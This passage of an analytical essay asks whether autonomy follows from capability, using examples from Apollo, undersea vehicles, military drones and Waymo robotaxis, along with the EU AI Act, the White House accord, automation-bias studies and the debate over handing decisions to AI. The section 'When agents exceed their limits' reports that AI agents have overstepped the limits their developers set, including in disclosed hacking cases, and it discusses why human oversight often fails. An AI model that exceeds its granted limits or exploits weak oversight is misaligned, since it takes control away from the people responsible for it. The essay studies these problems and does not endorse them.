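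The Apollo spacecraft are more direct evidence against the view that autonomy follows from capability. Their engineers first expected the astronauts to be little more than passengers, and Mindell says they imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to go home. The finished spacecraft had a far more flexible computer than its Soviet counterparts, but its crew had more to do than Soviet crews did. The designers used the extra capability to give the astronauts better control. Mindell calls this the "perfect five", after the middle of the ten-level scale, and considers it harder to build than full autonomy.

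These cases show that machines don't have to pass from manual to remote to autonomous in that order. They are weaker evidence about where other machines will end up. Scientists explore the sea floor because they want to see it, which gives them a reason to stay involved that someone sending a parcel doesn't have. Better communications also made supervision more useful, which may not happen elsewhere. Mindell's third myth, full autonomy, is also hard to test. If a vehicle mapped the sea alone for ten years, Mindell could still count it as a case of human control because people sent it there.

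### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The US military had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy" by 2012, when a task force of its advisory Defense Science Board recommended abandoning the levels. The task force's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), gives two main objections. The first is that levels suggest a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, when it can operate at several at once. A drone might hold its course by itself, for example, while a person works the camera. The second is that developers who treated the levels as a roadmap concentrated on the machine instead of on how it would work with its operators. They added specific functions that could fail badly in unexpected conditions and sometimes needed more staff to run.

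The task force's position was close to the design view. It wanted designers to decide which functions to give the computer and which to give a person, and to let that division change between phases of a mission and between ranks. A drone's operator, a team's leader and the mission's commander each make different decisions, and a computer could take over some of them at any rank.

But the task force also found that the military was underusing proven abilities such as automatic take-off and landing, following a planned route, and returning to base after losing contact. More than a decade later, Anthropic called this kind of gap a "deployment overhang". The task force blamed poor design, operators' lack of trust, and the rush to send drones to war before anyone had worked out how best to use them. It regarded most of these as obstacles to remove. So much of the gap between what drones could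 do and what they were allowed to do did not come from a considered decision to keep people in charge.

### Driverless cars

Cars are a harder test of Mindell's argument, because most passengers just want to arrive. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car drives itself without needing anyone to take over, but only within set limits, such as certain streets or weather. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

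Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project in 2009, disputes that a company can start at level 2 and work its way up, as the numbering of the levels might imply. It calls improving a level 2 system until it can drive alone a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). It argues that a system has to be built for level 4 from the start and to gain experience without a person in the car. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because its rival Tesla is trying the route that Waymo rejects.

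Independent evidence suggests that the middle levels have problems of their own. Mindell describes an Air France crash in which ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the automation handed control to pilots who had lost some of their manual skill. One pilot pulled back on the stick while the other pushed forward. A level 3 car relies on the same kind of sudden handover, which a level 4 car avoids. Mindell would rather improve the handover, and he points out that the airliner's computer could have held the plane steady for a while. Even so, a car with more autonomy can be safer than one with less, so the "perfect five" is a poor rule for cars.

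Forecasts about driverless cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, which did not happen. Mindell was too pessimistic. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, published when his book came out, he predicted that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful one, for both technical and social reasons. In a talk at Google that year, he welcomed cars that would let people text or relax in traffic jams, but had trouble imagining anyone asleep in the back. By July 2026, so many passengers were falling asleep that worried calls to the emergency services had become a news story. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door.

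Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. In the same data, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles from July to September, counting any contact, however minor. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

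### Where the cars may go, and who helps them

Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen. In September, those areas covered more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix but 130 in Dallas, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). Waymo expands them in steps. In October, it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

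The areas where driverless cars are allowed to operate can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to let them back at the end of July. This is a small example of people reducing a machine's autonomy while it could still drive, but it was too brief to count for much against the view that autonomy follows from capability.

Regulators also influence where and how driverless cars operate. In August, California's regulators approved a large expansion that brought the permitted area to 18 counties. Texas is introducing licences and requiring emergency plans after robotaxis got in the way of first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Reports of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses continued after a software fix, so federal officials are investigating whether the fix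 worked. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

Amazon's Zoox obtained a federal exemption from vehicle safety standards, but Tesla put its Cybercab taxis on the streets of Austin without going through that process and now faces an investigation (Bode, 2026). The competition view predicts pressure to act this way, though it is too early to say whether Tesla will gain from skipping that process.

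The cars also get help from people. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The agents give advice when a car's software is uncertain what to do, but they don't steer the car. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped car.

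Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California from July to September, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Passengers would notice fewer than that, because nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. If the stops were spread evenly, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, an average ride of 4.25 miles would have about a 2% chance of one. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so by this measure the cars didn't become more independent over those six months. As long as that rate holds, more driving means more work for the remote staff.

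Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies about their remote staff, argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. This fits what Mindell says about replacement, since Waymo removed the driver but created a different job, remote assistance, which lawmakers now want to regulate.

Still, a conventional fleet of 3,000 taxis needs a driver in every car on the road, so one helper for every 43 cars is a very large cut in human involvement, and Mindell's argument gives no reason to think the cut will stop there. The capability view therefore explains cars better than it explains submarines. People did hand over the driving once the cars could do it, even if it took most of two decades, and many of them trusted the cars enough to fall asleep. The design and institutional views better explain why the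 cars drive in Phoenix and not everywhere, why they left the freeways for part of the year, and why someone in Michigan or Manila still answers when they get stuck. Neither side can cite the cars as an example of independent judgment, because the passenger chooses the destination and even a level 5 car would only have to drive there.

### How far the comparison goes

Most of what slowed the spread of driverless cars won't slow software agents nearly as much. A company that wants driverless cars in another city has to buy the cars, find somewhere to keep them and often get a permit. Waymo raised $16 billion in February to expand, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. An AI company can copy a software agent at little cost and offer it to millions of people on the day it is ready, usually without asking a regulator.

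Mistakes by physical AI are also harder to undo. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that physical AI has no refresh button. A coding agent's user can often discard a bad change, so people can reasonably let the agent work alone much earlier.

General-purpose agents are harder to limit and evaluate than driverless cars, though. Driving is one kind of task, so a company can decide which streets its cars may use, and a regulator can compare collisions per million miles from one quarter to the next. Nobody can draw a similar boundary around an agent that might have to fix a program and then negotiate with a supplier, and a good record at the first job is little evidence of how it will do at the second. For open-ended research, Kinsey's undersea vehicles may be a better guide than cars. His difficulty was that the task was poorly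 defined and the surroundings kept changing, and a vehicle that could steer well still couldn't identify what was worth following.

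## Whether limits on autonomy hold

Even when people can write a clear limit for a general-purpose agent, they may later relax it or stop enforcing it, or the agent may exceed it. If either happened routinely, agents would end up with about as much autonomy as they can handle, regardless of what people intended.

### The rules so far

The main legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and helping judges interpret the law. Article 14 therefore covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but generally not one that repairs the employer's software, even if both run on the same model.

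The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that importers and distributors have duties too.

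Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, context and level of autonomy. It doesn't cap autonomy, so a company may use a more autonomous agent if it supervises the agent better. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face on a street camera to a database. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border work is exempt.

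These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties affected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final amendments moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

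The delay for Annex III uses is 16 months. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported in November, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The Commission's reasons for the delay included late technical standards and the cost to European companies. That cost is the kind of pressure the competition view predicts, though lawmakers postponed the duty rather than abolishing it.

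In the United States, the main agreement is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
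2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

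An auditor may also miss rare failures. If an agent breaks its limits in one session out of 100,000, an auditor who examines 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. A company that runs a million sessions a day would have about ten such failures every day. Auditors could improve their chances by choosing difficult cases or searching the company's own records, but they would need the company's cooperation. METR depended on such cooperation when it assessed Anthropic's research.

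Microsoft, which isn't one of the six, published its own draft code of conduct for AI models in September. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control. The draft ranks human control above an agent's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, must not try to evade oversight, and should fail at a task rather than get round a rule to finish it. Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on these principles. It plans to publish a revised code around the end of 2026 and use it for models developed from 2027.

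| Rule | Legal force | What it applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding | High-risk uses | Starts in December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies' most advanced models | First deadline on December 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft's draft code | Company policy | Microsoft's own models | Revised version due around the end of 2026 |

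Since August 2025, the EU has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but this requirement doesn't specify how often a person must be involved in an agent's work.

So none of these rules stops a company from giving its agents more autonomy as they improve. A company could meet every deadline in the accord and still let its agents ask for approval less often. Microsoft's draft code comes closest to a lasting limit, because it would apply no matter how capable a model became. But Microsoft can rewrite the code, and it may lose customers by following it.

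### Why a required human may add little

Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that told them when something needed their attention. They knew that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two thirds of the time.

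Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students, who may take a simulation less seriously than pilots take a flight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

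| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If radiologists had to sign off every result, they would, at these rates, correct between a fifth and just under half of the AI system's errors. More experienced radiologists corrected considerably more, although the most experienced group had only five people. The researchers also made the AI system's suggestions wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. If errors were rarer, radiologists would have less practice at spotting them and might do worse.

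Overseers may also lack the time to check every action. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 9,600 in that time, so the overseer could check only one in ten. More overseers would help, but ten people checking one agent would cancel much of the saving from using it.

In other cases, the person could intervene in time but doesn't know when it is needed. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads the top 20. The recruiter can reject a weak candidate from those 20, but if the agent put the best candidate in 400th place, the recruiter won't find out without reading the other 980 applications.

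Sometimes the overseer can't realistically intervene. The action may be over before they read about it, or the organisation may discourage them from stopping it. An employee who has to write a justification for every override, but not for agreeing with the system, will probably override it less.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He thinks requiring oversight can even do harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and lets officials blame whoever was overseeing it. He would instead make an agency show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before using the system.

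A regulator could apply the same idea to agents by asking companies to plant known errors and report how many their reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray displays. The results would show how well human reviewers detect errors, which a record of approvals can't show.

### Whether the law should require approvals

Anthropic advises against laws that require people to approve every action an agent takes. Approval fatigue supports this advice, because a tired reviewer's approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, but thinks it is too early to prescribe how they should do so.

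The evidence for this alternative is weaker. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, but the study didn't measure how many harmful actions they noticed or missed. The students in the flight experiment also monitored a machine rather than approving its actions, and they overlooked much of what the aid didn't mention. Automation bias is therefore a problem for both kinds of oversight.

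Anthropic's evidence also comes mainly from programming, which the company acknowledges in its study is unusually easy to supervise. A rule for hospitals shouldn't be based on how programmers behave. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the outcome, since its agents are worth more to customers who don't have to approve every step.

The best argument for a fixed requirement is that an inspector can check whether a company has met it, for example by looking in a log to see whether a named person approved a payment before it went out. Whether a person was "in a position to intervene" is a matter of opinion, and a company's lawyers can argue that almost any arrangement qualifies. A fixed requirement also suits actions that nobody can undo, because a monitor who notices such an action a minute later can't do much about it.

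Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If the law required approval only for those, an agent that made 500 calls would need to ask about four times instead of 500, which wouldn't exhaust anyone's attention. However, Claude classified the calls, and mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one would let it through without approval. The share could also be much higher for an agent that handles payments than for one that edits code.

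Anthropic is probably right to argue against requiring approval for every action, but its argument doesn't count against a narrower rule. The EU already has one, which requires two people to confirm a remote identification. It applies to a single decision with serious consequences, and the two people at least have something definite to compare. They could still share a bias, particularly if both see the system's answer before they look at the faces.

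### When agents exceed their limits

The design view assumes an agent stays within the autonomy people grant it. Agents have sometimes acted outside the limits their developers intended, and Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed such cases.

Many safety researchers see this as a property of capable systems. Training rewards success at a task, and a more capable agent can find more ways to succeed, including some that nobody thought to rule out. METR's finding that agents often overreached on hard tasks fits this explanation. If it is right, limits that hold for today's agents may fail for more capable ones, and agents could exercise more autonomy without anyone deciding to grant it.

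Greater capability could also reduce overreach. Some overreach happens because an agent misunderstands what its user authorised, and a more capable model should misunderstand less often. How often agents exceed their limits may therefore depend on whether their understanding of those limits improves faster than their ability to get round them.

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender reject this way of describing the problem. They argue that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from companies to their products, and that the real failure in the disclosed hacking cases was inadequate security. A company that says its model escaped control makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from the people who decided how to test it and what to connect it to.

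The two sides disagree partly about causes and partly about blame, and one can agree with the safety researchers about causes and with Gebru and Bender about blame. A drug can have side effects because of its chemistry, and its manufacturer is still responsible for testing it and warning patients. Likewise, if agents tend to exceed their limits, a company that knows this has more reason to secure its systems. The AI Act takes the same approach by placing duties on companies and other organisations, never on the AI system.

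If poor security is the only reason agents exceed their limits, then companies that fix it should see few further cases, even with much better models. If capability matters as well, new cases should keep appearing in systems that were secure enough for earlier models. Outsiders can't yet tell which is happening, because companies choose what to disclose, and a rise in reported cases could mean more failures, better detection or more agents in use.

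Under either explanation, a company can limit what an agent can do by withholding a tool, isolating a test or delaying a release, regardless of what the agent has learned. But if the safety researchers are right, the company would have to keep strengthening these controls just to hold exercised autonomy at its current level.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should keep control. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. On this view, refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

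Supporters compare this to driverless cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison works for decisions whose results people can count, such as collisions per million miles. It works less well for deciding how a society should spend its money, because people disagree about what a good result is, and better performance can't settle that disagreement.

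Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI, and he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, which applies the competition view to war. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to the humans in them, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources. But he has said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

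Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman later called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". He also supports connecting brains to computers to help people keep up.

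Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes even if it could govern more efficiently. According to Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks the second kind of autonomy is often desirable and will save many lives.

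He would still slow or stop some automation, to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision. The second concern applies to his own company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code by September and that this speeds up work on the next model.

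Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The accusation has some basis, since OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse both act on people's accounts without constant supervision, much as Anthropic's agents act on people's code. But the accusation doesn't rebut the Axios report, which was about what people at Anthropic believe. Axios stood by the report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

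The executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. All of them sell agents that do more and more work alone, and none of Amodei, Altman and Wang says that AI should govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that finance, politics and science will become too complicated for people to understand, so that people lose control without agreeing to give it up. That could happen without any of the executives proposing it.

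Some cases are also hard to classify under Amodei's distinction between tasks and government. A hospital's agent that assigns beds is completing a task, but it is also deciding which patients have to wait, without their agreement. A system that distributes economic resources would do the same on a much larger scale, and it is unclear from Amodei's reply whether he would count that as a task or as government.
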